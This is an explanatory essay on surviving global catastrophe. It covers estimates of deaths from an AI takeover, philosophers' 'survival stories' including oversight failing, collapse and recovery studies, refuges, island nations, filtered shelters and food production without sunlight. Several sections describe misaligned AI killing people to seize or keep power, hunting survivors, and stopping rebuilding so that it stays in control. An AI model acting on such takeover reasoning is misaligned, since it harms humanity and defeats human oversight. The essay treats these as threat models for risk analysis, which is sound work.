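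Slight care does much less to prevent deaths during the takeover itself. An AI may kill people to improve its chances of winning or keeping power, and earlier failed attempts could kill many more. If expansion doesn't wipe everyone out, Greenblatt expects these causes to kill about 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. He adds a 4 per cent chance that an AI causes extinction because it actively wants people dead, or wants to alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them.

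These figures add up to roughly a 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. Across all cases, the expected death toll is about half of all people, but this is an average over very different outcomes, some of which kill almost nobody.

The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent. One reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes shares many of his intuitions but gives at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that an AI would have even a small reason to keep people alive. The reader argues that making an AI care about people for their own sake would require a lot of success in alignment, and that developers who managed it would probably have prevented the takeover too. With 15 per cent instead of 85, Greenblatt's multiplication gives 12 per cent instead of 68, which makes extinction the likely result of a takeover by an AI that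 expands fast.

This is a serious objection to relying on care, although alignment could fail only partly, leaving an AI that cares somewhat about people but more about other goals. It is hard to say anything useful about trade with aliens. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, so his numbers are most useful for finding out where people disagree. He also thinks that moderate disagreement about the death toll shouldn't change what most people do, since the survivors of a takeover would still have lost control of the future.

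### Four ways to avoid doom

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) consider how humanity could survive AI for a few thousand years. They start earlier, before anyone knows whether AI will become powerful enough to take over. They define "doom" as extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. AI systems running the government would not count as doom if people kept a good deal of freedom in their own lives. Greenblatt might therefore count people whom an AI kept in a shelter as survivors, while these philosophers might count them as victims of doom.

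Their argument for doom has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each premise could fail in two ways, which gives four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau.** Building extremely powerful AI proves too difficult. The trouble with this story is that AI systems may help to design better ones. Millions of systems that were merely as intelligent as people could also be dangerous if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons.
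- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. Each developer has an incentive to continue, so a ban may need a shock, such as an accident that AI clearly caused and that no small fix would have prevented. Nobody was injured at Three Mile Island in 1979, yet the accident did a lot to hold back nuclear power in the United States.
- **Alignment.** Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity. They need not be kind, and one that only wanted to do mathematics might be harmless. But most goals require resources that people also use, and if an AI simply left for space, companies would build a more useful one.
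- **Oversight.** People can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Human supervisors and off-switches sometimes fail, though, and small risks accumulate. With an invented risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

The stories imply different policies, which can conflict. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that saves a small city from an AI in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They think anyone who puts their hopes in a ban should plan how to use an accident, or a near miss, to get one, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

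To estimate the chance of doom, they multiply the chances that each story fails, assuming each time that the earlier ones have already failed. They illustrate this with several imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
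| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The first four percentages in each row are the chances that a story succeeds. The pessimist's chance of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ by a factor of nine on each story. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers and conclude that the chance of doom is significant, say at least 5 per cent. Someone who gives an 80 per cent chance that at least one of the two plateaus succeeds must still give a more than 75 per cent chance that alignment or oversight succeeds to keep doom below 5 per cent.

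The calculation makes disagreements easier to locate, but it doesn't show which row is right. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the paper, Grossi (2025) warns about the philosophical limitations of such "linear" models of risk. The result also depends on the number of stories. If each has even odds, four stories leave a 6.25 per cent chance of doom, and a fifth would cut it to about 3 per cent. An extra story only helps if it could still succeed after the first four had failed. One such story might be that several misaligned AIs would hold each other in check. Cappelen and colleagues treat this as a marginal kind of oversight, though they accept that one could add a category for other stories.

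### Would a shelter help?

Many people regard shelters as useless against a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people at almost everything). They are mostly right if the AI hunts survivors. It could anticipate where people would hide, and Existential Risk Observatory's point about time also applies here, because the AI can wait until a bunker's supplies run out. Hiding only gives people more time, which is useful if the AI might break down or lose power in the meantime.

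A hidden group of people might outlast a weaker AI. In RAND's pandemic scenario, isolated communities are the main obstacle to extinction, because the AI would have to reach them after the society that maintained it had collapsed. Outlasting the AI this way requires one that can bring down civilisation but still depends on it, which hardly describes a superintelligence in full control.

A shelter from an indifferent AI would have to withstand whatever the AI did to the planet, but it wouldn't have to be secret, because the AI wouldn't be looking for anyone. If the AI fought a short war for power and then left for space, a shelter could work as well as in any other war. If it boiled the oceans, the people inside would eventually die. Greenblatt estimates that expansion accounts for about 15 of the 25 percentage points of extinction risk, and an active wish to kill people for only 4. By that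 estimate, most of the risk comes from AIs that aren't hunting anyone, and an ordinary bunker wouldn't protect people from most of it. An AI that cared slightly about people would keep them alive whether or not they had built a bunker.

Shelters look most useful during the struggle for power, especially if the AI loses. Greenblatt thinks mass deaths are more likely if the AIs are weaker, or if there are many rogue AIs, since one of them might benefit from a pandemic. He notes that measures that don't prevent a takeover in the long run could still reduce deaths from failed attempts. People who sheltered through such a pandemic might find humans still in charge afterward.

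## Could survivors cooperate and rebuild?

Enough people would probably live through most collapses for humanity to avoid extinction. It is less certain whether they would rebuild industry and working institutions, or how they would treat each other in the meantime. Much of the debate goes back to Luisa Rodriguez's 2020 study, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* She assumed that each of three hypothetical catastrophes had brought down civilisation, and asked whether the survivors would die out within about a generation. She did not estimate how likely the catastrophes are, or assess whether the survivors would get stuck at a low level of technology.

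### Three imaginary collapses

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial deaths | 50% | 90% | 99.99% |
| People left | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Other damage | None | Infrastructure, severe cooling | Infrastructure, severe cooling |
| Example | Pandemic | Nuclear war | War with nuclear and biological weapons |
| People left after hunger, violence and other shocks | 10 to 100 million | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Tens of thousands |
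| Extinction | "Exceedingly unlikely" | "Very unlikely" | "Fairly unlikely" |

The words in the last row stand for ranges of probability. Judging by readers' replies to the study, "very unlikely" means 1 to 10 per cent, and her highest figure for any of the cases is about 30 per cent. One sentence in the study calls extinction "fairly likely" in Case 3, but a reader pointed out that this looks like a mistake, since the rest of the study says the opposite.

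In Case 1, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. The roads and power stations would still be there, and she finds it hard to imagine four billion survivors failing to keep them running in at least some places. Most of the experts she spoke to agreed, but a few thought that modern economies are so interconnected that losing half the population, or even less, could make civilisation collapse.

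Case 2 adds cold and radiation. Models of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia suggest that temperatures would fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but only 5 to 10°C in the Southern, so people could probably still farm in Australia, New Zealand and perhaps parts of South America and Central Africa. A 1983 study estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would cover about 30 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere with lethal fallout. The two countries now have about 2,500 megatons, so Rodriguez scales the estimate down to 7.5 per cent. Billions of people could still live in that area, because 95 per cent of humanity lives on a tenth of the land, but much of the world would remain habitable.

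The new danger in Case 3 is isolation. Rodriguez thinks a group needs somewhere between 100 and 1,000 people to have enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, and 800,000 survivors could be living in 80,000 bands of ten. If the bands were spread evenly over the world's land, each would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. But survivors would head for water, roads and cities, so she expects them to meet unless fear of disease or violence keeps them apart for a generation. Even without damage to infrastructure or the climate, she thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

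She calls the study a first step. The times she reports spending on each question add up to between 13 and 23 hours, including one to two hours on conflict in each of the two cases where she treats it separately. Her sources range from academic papers and expert interviews to what she calls "random unvetted websites". The ranking of the three cases seems fairly safe, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

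### What would the survivors live on?

At first, survivors would live on what was left over. Rodriguez calls this the "grace period", a term from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. Shops would still have food, pharmacies would have medicine, and people could siphon fuel out of petrol stations. They would also have knives, matches and plastic bottles, which would make survival much easier than it was for their distant ancestors.

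Supplies last longer when there are fewer survivors. A stock that would feed four billion people for six months would feed 800 million for two and a half years. It would feed 800,000 for 2,500 years if food never spoiled, so the limit in Case 3 is shelf life rather than quantity.

Rodriguez's figures for larger populations are inconsistent. In her study, the supplies would support billions of people for several months to a year. But in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she said that after a 50 per cent loss, food and water would last less than a week even with strict rationing, and grain might last a week or two. One reader of the study estimated that supplies would last about seven months if the disaster struck at the end of the year, and about half that if it struck just before the northern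 harvest. Many countries hold about six months of grain, while many others hold almost none.

After that, people would have to produce their own food. Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers today. If half of them died in Case 1 and only a tenth of the rest could keep farming without modern supplies, at least 50 million people could still feed themselves.

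Everyone else would have to learn, and stranded explorers have often failed to. More than 100 men on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for thousands of years, because they didn't know how to hunt there. Rodriguez replies that survivors of a collapse would have libraries and skilled neighbours. She searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved several such expeditions, and found almost all of it or a close substitute. But catching a seal is much harder than reading how to do it, and she says her biggest uncertainty about Case 1 is whether she underestimates how hard it is to live on basic knowledge.

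According to the most detailed reply to the study, the study's forecast for Case 1 is much too pessimistic. If half of humanity died, each survivor would have twice as much stored food and good farmland, and could use the better half of the machines. Agriculture makes up only about 5 per cent of the world economy, and most of that effort goes into meat, expensive fruit and other things people could do without, so there would be plenty of spare workers. Survivors could also eat the world's cattle, sheep, pigs and goats, which number more than three billion. The reply therefore rejects both the collapse and the fall to between 10 and 100 million people.

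Another reader thinks that workers would stay at home if a disease was on course to kill half the population, and found that soldiers could not feasibly replace them. If people then stopped cooperating in groups larger than about a hundred, they might have to hunt and gather, and could drive the animals and plants they needed to extinction. The two readers mostly agree about how much food and machinery there would be, but disagree about what frightened people would do.

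### Eighty groups

Rodriguez's main argument against extinction is that survivors would live in many different places, and all of the groups would have to fail. In Case 3, suppose that 800,000 people live in 80 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 90 per cent chance of dying out. (She would not go higher than this for groups of that size.) If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is:

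0.9⁸⁰ ≈ 0.00022

This is about 1 in 4,600, which she rounds to 1 in 5,000. But if each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 per cent. Nobody has the data to determine whether a group of 10,000 people would have a 90 or a 99 per cent chance of dying out after the end of civilisation.

The number of groups matters just as much. If there are eight groups of 100,000 and each has an 80 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is about 17 per cent. One reader also noticed that in the first two cases she starts the calculation with everyone who survives the initial catastrophe, although she expects hunger and violence to kill most of them. Counting only those who survive the hunger and violence would give fewer or smaller groups.

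The weakest premise is independence. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance of a common cause, meaning something that reaches all 80 groups and kills everyone. The chance of extinction is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00022 ≈ 0.0502

The total is now about 5 per cent, roughly 230 times as high as before. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause, so doubling the number of groups would make almost no difference.

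The groups' chances of survival may not be independent even if no single event kills everyone. The 90 per cent figure is an average over unknowns, such as how cold the world gets and for how long. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be bad, so that each group has an 81 per cent chance of dying out, or terrible, so that each has a 99 per cent chance, which still averages 90 per cent. In bad conditions, at least one group almost certainly survives, but in terrible conditions there is a 45 per cent chance that none does. The overall chance of extinction is therefore about 22 per cent, rather than 1 in 4,600.

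Rodriguez says her calculations would underestimate the risk if the groups' fates were correlated. She notes that a nuclear winter would affect everyone to some extent, and that survivors everywhere might be too shocked and distrustful to work together. She still thinks independence is "a pretty robust assumption" in Case 3, because the groups would be small, scattered and isolated. Distance protects people from someone else's flood or contaminated well, but much less from several years without a summer. Her arithmetic does show that local bad luck is very unlikely to cause human extinction, so anyone who expects extinction after a collapse should be able to name a cause that acts almost everywhere.

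### What if the AI is still running?

An AI that survived the collapse it caused could be that kind of cause. Rodriguez doesn't consider this possibility, which would change several parts of her argument.

Many AI systems would stop working after a collapse because they would lose power. She notes that electricity would fail within 4 to 24 hours in some places, though a very robust plant such as the Hoover Dam might run for years without people. An AI that still worked a year later would either have been lucky with its power supply or be able to run and repair its own.

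If the AI hunted survivors, being scattered would protect them much less. Rodriguez expects isolated groups to find each other with beacons and radios, but these would also reveal their locations to the AI. An AI could hunt survivors without being misaligned. According to one reply to her study, the risk of extinction from war lies mostly in much larger future arsenals, which might include billions of drones that hunt survivors. Such drones would remain dangerous if the people who launched them had died and nobody else could call them off.

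An AI that wanted to stay in control might leave scattered farmers alone because they couldn't threaten it. A town that rebuilt a power station and a computer industry might become a threat, so the AI might let people live but stop every attempt to rebuild. The collapse would then be permanent, and therefore an existential catastrophe, even if millions of people survived.

Other possibilities are less bad. Malicious software that kept attacking anything connected to a network would slow rebuilding, but it wouldn't stop people from growing food. If people had caused the collapse by misusing an obedient AI, survivors who could power a copy might find it very useful for learning to farm or repair a pump.

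### Would people turn on one another?

Sociologists who study disasters mostly find that survivors cooperate, in contrast to the looting and panic usually shown in films. Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the Disaster Research Center in the United States, argued for decades that panic is rare and that survivors usually help each other before official help arrives. Lee Clarke reached a similar conclusion in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002). In *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009), the writer Rebecca Solnit describes improvised kitchens and rescue parties after disasters from the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 to Hurricane Katrina. She also discusses "elite panic", in which officials who expect a mob do more harm than the public. After Katrina, for example, the authorities in New Orleans moved police from rescue work to stopping looters.

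Rodriguez accepts this research but doubts that it applies to a collapse. People hit by a hurricane can expect outside help, so they can share food knowing that more will arrive in a few days. They also expect the police and courts to be working again soon, and they will have to live with their neighbours afterwards. After a global collapse, no outside help would come, and a family that gave away food in the first month might starve several months later.

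Famines are a better comparison in this respect, and the evidence from them is less encouraging. The anthropologist Robert Dirks's review, *Social Responses During Severe Food Shortages and Famine* (1980), describes three stages. People are more generous than usual when food first runs short. As the shortage goes on, they share with fewer and fewer people, until they help only close relatives. In the last stage, even families may break up. A researcher who visited only in the first few weeks would see roughly the same generosity that the disaster sociologists report.

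People can keep cooperating through years of terrible violence, as civil wars show. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), a review by Bauer and colleagues, found that people who had experienced violence in war often became more willing to help others and take part in community life. The effect seems to be strongest within their own group, and the cooperation that helps a village run a farm can also help it run a militia. People also keep improvising in wartime. Wiblin and Harris mention Bosnians who put car engines in rivers to generate electricity.

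Cooperation within groups may be enough for the species to survive. Some groups only have to feed themselves and raise children, even if they are hostile to their neighbours. Recovery requires more, because running a railway or making fertiliser depends on strangers being able to trust each other.

Rodriguez's views on violence are hard to reconcile. In the study, she expects more than 97 per cent of the four billion survivors of Case 1 to die during a period of violent competition, leaving at most 100 million. In the interview a year later, she emphasises how rarely people react to disasters with violence, and how much they gain from farming together. Both could be true if the violence came first and a small minority with weapons did most of it. She argues that people would mostly stop fighting once there was enough food for everyone left, because fighting would then be more dangerous than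 sharing.

Readers thought this argument treated survivors as too rational. Wars also start because leaders want power or people want revenge, and survivors would have billions of deaths to avenge. Two groups that both wanted peace could still fight if each feared that the other would attack first. One reader expects some groups to regain the use of weapons of mass destruction before anyone restores treaties or the rule of law. This could make a partial collapse more dangerous than a complete one, because more of the weapons would still work.

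The three historical cases discussed in Rodriguez's interview with Wiblin and Harris are less reassuring than they first appear. About a third of the people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki died, yet trains were running on about the second day, and homes that were still standing had power again within about a month. But the rest of Japan could send help. Rodriguez says she hasn't heard of fighting during the Black Death, and wages rose afterwards because workers were scarce. But mobs across Europe massacred Jewish communities, blaming them for the plague. Society still held together, which suggests that it can recover even when people behave badly.

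The third case, Cuba's shortages, lasted much longer than an ordinary disaster. When the country lost its Soviet supplies of fuel and fertiliser around 1990, it bred oxen to pull ploughs and rationed food. Farming became much less productive, but there was no mass starvation. This is good evidence that people can adapt to years of shortage without turning on each other, but weaker evidence about collapse, because Cuba had some warning and its government never stopped working.

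### Could they get industry back?

Survivors would know that engines, vaccines and electric light are possible, and they would have examples to take apart. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that the most useful knowledge tends to be the most widespread. A collapse might kill every specialist in some branch of telecommunications, but survivors would almost certainly still know that germs cause disease. Even if 99 per cent of people died, many chemists with doctorates would survive. She expects recovery to take a couple of thousand years at most.

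Ord is also optimistic in *The Precipice*, because isolated peoples built civilisations several times without any example to follow. Survivors would also start with domesticated crops and animals, and could reforge metal from ruins, which is easier than smelting ore. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), puts the chance of recovery at about 95 per cent if survivors have coal and about 90 per cent if they don't. MacAskill advised Rodriguez on her research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

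Population is probably not the main obstacle. At 2.2 per cent a year, the fastest global rate ever, it grows tenfold in a little over a century, and recovery from Case 3 would take a little over four centuries. Rodriguez also gives a slower figure of 240 years for each tenfold increase, or almost a thousand years for Case 3. Even that is quite optimistic, since it assumes growth of nearly 1 per cent a year, which farming societies rarely sustained for long.

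Skills are easier to lose than knowledge in books. In a small population, there may be nobody in the next generation as good as the best boat-builder or toolmaker in the last, so each generation gets a little worse. Rodriguez mentions one account in which a group of Tasmanians lost the ability to make fire this way. Surviving examples don't always help people recover a lost skill. Roman concrete buildings stood all over Europe, but people didn't start using concrete again until about 1800.

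A reader of her study worries that survivors might have too little reason to make anything. Scavenging is easier than manufacturing at first, but the supplies keep shrinking, and scavenging teaches people few useful skills and gives armed groups something to fight over. The reader compares this to the former Soviet Union, where selling a factory for scrap could be more profitable than running it.

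Fuel is a harder problem. The first industrial societies used coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since burned much of the fuel that was easiest to reach. They have also mined much of the most accessible phosphate rock, which farmers need for fertiliser and which ends up in lakes and oceans after use. This wouldn't matter much in the first decades, because a few survivors would have the mines and wells of a much larger population, but it would matter a great deal if rebuilding took a thousand years and the equipment rusted away.

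In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), the historian of collapse Luke Kemp argues that ordinary people often benefited from earlier collapses, because the states that fell had mostly lived off them. They could go back to farming and no longer had to pay taxes. But he thinks a modern collapse would be far worse, because most people now depend on global systems and can't grow their own food, governments have nuclear weapons, and the climate is becoming less hospitable. So the record of people surviving the fall of empires is weaker evidence about a future collapse than it seems.

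The prospect of long-lasting climate change has also made Rodriguez less optimistic about recovery since her original research. Very high temperatures could persist for hundreds of thousands of years, which might make farming much harder than it was for the people who invented it.

### What if it happens again?

Something else could kill the survivors while they rebuild, though natural disasters are probably a small part of this risk. Humans and their close relatives have lasted between 100,000 and a million years, which suggests that natural disasters rarely cause their extinction. An annual risk of 1 in 100,000 adds up to about 2 per cent over 2,000 years of recovery, and an annual risk of 1 in a million adds up to 0.2 per cent.

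Human-caused disasters are a bigger worry, because nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens might outlast the institutions that controlled them. A successful recovery would also bring back the technology that caused the first collapse. If that technology was AI, the survivors' descendants would have to decide whether to build it again, perhaps without good records of what went wrong.

Humanity is less likely to recover from several collapses than from one. If it has a 90 per cent chance of recovering from each collapse, it has about a 73 per cent chance of recovering from three in a row, and about a 35 per cent chance of recovering from ten. The chance of recovery would probably fall with each collapse, because every industrial society uses up some of the fuel and phosphate that the next one would need. It could also rise if people learned from the previous collapse, or if they rebuilt with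 solar and hydroelectric power without depending on coal.

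## What can societies do in advance to keep people alive?

Societies can prepare for a catastrophe on different scales. A cupboard of tinned food can get one household through a bad week, a refuge for 150 people might keep the species going, and a plan for producing food without electricity or sunlight might keep billions alive. Philosophers have given refuges a lot of attention, but food plans could save far more people.

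### What a refuge would need

Karim Jebari's *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy* (2014) starts from the worry that humanity may die out from something nobody has thought of. Engineers protect against unforeseen failures by adding barriers that work independently, and Jebari proposes refuges as one such barrier.

Jebari's refuge would be underground and far from cities and military bases. It would have provisions for at least a few decades, so the residents would grow some of their food in hydroponic gardens and fish tanks. These need a lot of electricity, and Jebari suggests using a small nuclear reactor to supply it. About 150 people aged 18 to 40 would live there, because that is a common estimate of how many stable relationships one person can maintain. The government would draft them at random, as courts draft jurors, and replace them every year or so.

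Jebari wants bunkers to be occupied at all times, unlike Cold War bunkers, which mostly stood empty until an emergency. A disease could spread for weeks before anyone had symptoms, so people who fled to a bunker after the first deaths might bring the infection with them. People already living there would only have to close the door, which they should be able to seal from inside. Jebari also considers a temporary lock that would close automatically after a signal such as a crash in the global stock index, to keep residents from rushing out to find their relatives.

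Some of these features work against each other. Jebari wants the location to be a state secret, but about 150 new people would learn it every year. Each change of residents could also bring in an infection. He would quarantine newcomers for at least a few weeks, which helps only if symptoms or tests reveal the infection within that time.

Jebari compares the cost of his refuge with that of a colony on the Moon. Scaling up an estimate for a four-person base, he gets about $700 billion to build a colony for 80 people and $150 billion a year to run it. A large American nuclear submarine, which houses 155 people, costs about $2 billion. A refuge could cost ten times as much as the submarine and still cost far less than the Moon colony, but this doesn't show that it is the best way to spend $20 billion on Earth.

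### Does the world already have refuges?

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, describes building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people in the refuge will survive it, and that they can then help civilisation recover when nobody else could. If the chances of these are 1, 50 and 2 per cent respectively (invented figures), the refuge makes the difference in 1 case out of 10,000.

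Beckstead mostly doubts the second and third conditions. In "overkill" disasters, the refuge fails too. He counts runaway AI as overkill, which fits an AI that hunts survivors but not every kind of takeover. In "underkill" disasters, enough people survive elsewhere to rebuild without the refuge. Refuges are also little help if the environment stays ruined for a very long time.

Many people already live or work in places that would protect them. By the figures Beckstead cites, Switzerland has 300,000 communal bunkers, with room for its whole population and 4.5 months of food. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, whose crews of more than 100 can stay underwater for over 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples also know how to live without modern technology. The people in a new refuge would be the only survivors of a pandemic only if it reached all of these groups.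 Beckstead can think of only two proposed disasters that might leave them as sole survivors, an engineered pandemic and nuclear weapons designed to spread long-lived radiation everywhere, and he finds both doubtful.

This objection is strong against refuges meant only to prevent extinction, but weaker if the aim is recovery. Beckstead mentions the view that industrial civilisation arose from an unusual set of cultural practices and might never have appeared without them. If so, peoples who have always avoided modern technology might survive for thousands of years without industrialising. A refuge could also keep farmers, doctors, tools and seeds together, while survivors elsewhere struggled to find each other. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) likewise treats refuges as a way to rebuild, and lists isolation and self-sufficiency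 among the qualities a successful one needs.

In a famine, a secret refuge might keep its food while people outside fought over theirs or shared it so widely that nobody had enough. But an armed group that seized a grain store could also keep food for itself. Beckstead suspects that governments would do more good by funding ordinary biosecurity and nuclear security, spreading useful skills and supplies, or testing ways to expand food production quickly than by building refuges.

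### Whole islands

An island nation is a refuge with millions of people in it, so it could keep hospitals, universities and some industry going. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, proposed a method for ranking island states so that governments would know where preparation would be most useful, and tested it on 20 of them.

Covid then provided a partial test. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reports that islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it, many of them islands, had about 2 fewer deaths per 100,000 than normal in 2020 and 2021, while other places had 166.5 more. But ships kept bringing these places fuel and medicine, and in a far deadlier pandemic the ships might stop coming.

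Loss of trade is also the main problem in a nuclear winter, when soot from burning cities blocks sunlight. Boyd and Wilson, in *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, looked at a worst case with 150 million tonnes of soot. Of 38 island nations, only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu still produced at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day. Australia could feed tens of millions of extra people. (These are preliminary results. Boyd and Wilson revised some of their figures during peer review, but not their main conclusions.)

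New Zealand shows why a country needs fuel as well as food. It has closed its only oil refinery and imports all its refined fuel, and almost all its food travels by road. Without diesel, farmers couldn't harvest much of what they grew or get it to the cities. Ord wrote that it was hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't keep most of its technology and institutions. Boyd and Wilson disagree, and think it could fall back to an eighteenth-century farming society. The size of the harvest is also uncertain. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* cites models in which New Zealand's crop yields fall by 8 to 61 per cent.

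Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents and found no place that withstands every global catastrophe they considered. Australia came up most often as resilient, but it depends on trade, and its alliance with the United States could make it a target. Protection against one hazard often increases exposure to another. For example, remoteness keeps out a virus but delays help after a power failure. A large industrial base can produce unusual foods when crops fail, but it relies on the digital systems that a cyberattack would disable. The number of times a country came up is only a rough guide to its resilience, because the review included factors mentioned only once and a small group of researchers wrote much of the work on Australia and New Zealand.

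Competent government, low corruption, low inequality and trust between citizens involve few such trade-offs. They appeared to help against every type of catastrophe in the review, and governments can change them, unlike an island's location.

### How a biological shelter works

A biological shelter protects a small group from germs in the air outside. It can be much simpler than Jebari's refuge. A fan draws outside air through a high-efficiency filter of the kind hospitals use. The filter stops at least 99.97 per cent of particles of the size hardest to catch. Germs usually travel in droplets or on particles, so it catches nearly all of them. The people inside eat stored food, and the constant airflow supplies oxygen and removes the carbon dioxide they breathe out.

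Every building has cracks, and wind can push unfiltered air in through them. The fan blows in enough air to keep the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air flows out through the cracks.

A small leak matters more than the quality of the filter. If all the air passes through the filter, the air inside carries at most 0.03 per cent as many particles as the air outside. If 1 per cent of the incoming air gets around the filter, the figure rises to about 1.03 per cent, 34 times as high. A better filter would barely lower that figure, but sealing the gap or running a stronger fan would reduce it.

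The door is another weak point because anyone who comes in could be infected, including people returning with supplies. An airlock limits how much outside air enters with them, but it can't detect an infection, so arrivals would need to stay in a separate room with its own air for as long as symptoms might take to appear.

This kind of shelter is designed for an airborne pandemic. It also keeps out radioactive dust, but radiation passes through thin walls, so protection from fallout also requires thick earth or concrete. Particle filters don't stop toxic gases, which require activated carbon or other special filters. The shelter doesn't protect against blast or fire. If the power fails and the fan has no backup, the extra pressure disappears within moments. The people inside also need enough food to outlast the pandemic.

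### Food without electricity, fertiliser or fuel

A long, worldwide failure of the power grid would also cause a food crisis, because factories couldn't make fertiliser and pesticides, and refineries couldn't make diesel. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated how far harvests would fall. They used global data to relate the yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat to fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil, then predicted yields with the industrial inputs reduced or gone.

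In the first year, when farmers could still ration existing stocks, yields fell by between 15 and 37 per cent, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, yields fell by 35 to 48 per cent. The worst losses, of up to 75 per cent, were in Europe, the Americas and parts of India, China and Indonesia. Most African countries lost less, because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs today.

The real losses could well be larger. Moersdorf and colleagues had to leave out modern crop varieties because the data weren't good enough, and they say this probably makes their estimates too low. They also had to infer the use of machinery from how farmers till the soil. A comparison between places also can't fully capture a sudden change, because farmers whose tractors stop working don't have the oxen, or the skill to use them, that farmers who never had tractors do.

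Part of each harvest feeds animals rather than people. Suppose, as a simplification, that people eat 60 of every 100 tonnes of grain harvested and animals eat the other 40. If yields fell by 40 per cent, people could still eat as much grain as before, though they would have very little meat. This only works if governments redirect the grain quickly and lorries can still move it, which is doubtful without fuel.

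ALLFED and others look for foods that people could produce after such a disaster. Many of these foods need working factories, so Moersdorf and colleagues think the main hope after a loss of infrastructure is to adapt traditional farming. Electricity from improvised sources might help with the most urgent tasks. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* describes a study of modified cars that run on gas from heated wood and generate power for vital services.

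### Food without sunlight

If soot or volcanic particles blocked the sun, factories might still work, but crops would fail in many places. In the modelling that Boyd and Wilson use, calorie production in the United States falls by about 11 per cent with 5 million tonnes of soot, 59 per cent with 27 million and 99 per cent with 150 million. They mention one estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would produce 30 million tonnes, with a range of 14 to 66 million. Some researchers doubt that a nuclear winter would happen at all.

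*Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to keep people fed in such disasters. Farmers could move hardier crops to places where they would still grow, and coastal countries could farm seaweed, which needs less light and warmth than most crops. Factories could make sugar from wood or grow edible microbes on natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* concludes that low-cost foods based on current technology could provide adequate diets, even for the people most at risk, though some vitamins or minerals might run short.

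That conclusion assumes an effective response in which production grows fast. Whether this would happen is probably the largest uncertainty, because the technology matters little if nobody has planned how to convert a paper mill into a sugar factory, or if the first countries to run short of food ban exports. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* finds that yield losses from reduced sunlight would probably disrupt the food trade more than yield losses from damaged infrastructure. A nuclear war could cause both at once, which would rule out many of the factory-made foods just when they were needed.

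These preparations are still among the more promising, because they could save a very large number of people and much of the work consists of trials, factory designs and agreements between governments. Jehn and colleagues report that most countries spend little or nothing preparing for global catastrophes.

### What governments tell households

Official advice to households covers much shorter emergencies. Sweden's civil contingencies agency sent every household a new edition of its brochure *In Case of Crisis or War* in 2024. The agency asks people to be able to manage for at least a week, with water, food that is easy to prepare, warm clothes and bedding, a battery-powered radio and some cash. If most people can look after themselves, the authorities can first help those who can't.

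The European Commission's Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 aims for households to have enough supplies for at least 72 hours. Ready.gov, the American government's preparedness website, recommends food for several days and a gallon (3.8 litres) of water per person per day. The American Red Cross suggests three days of supplies for an evacuation and two weeks for staying at home.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that help will arrive or services will return within days or weeks. That is less likely if the same fault has also disabled neighbouring regions.

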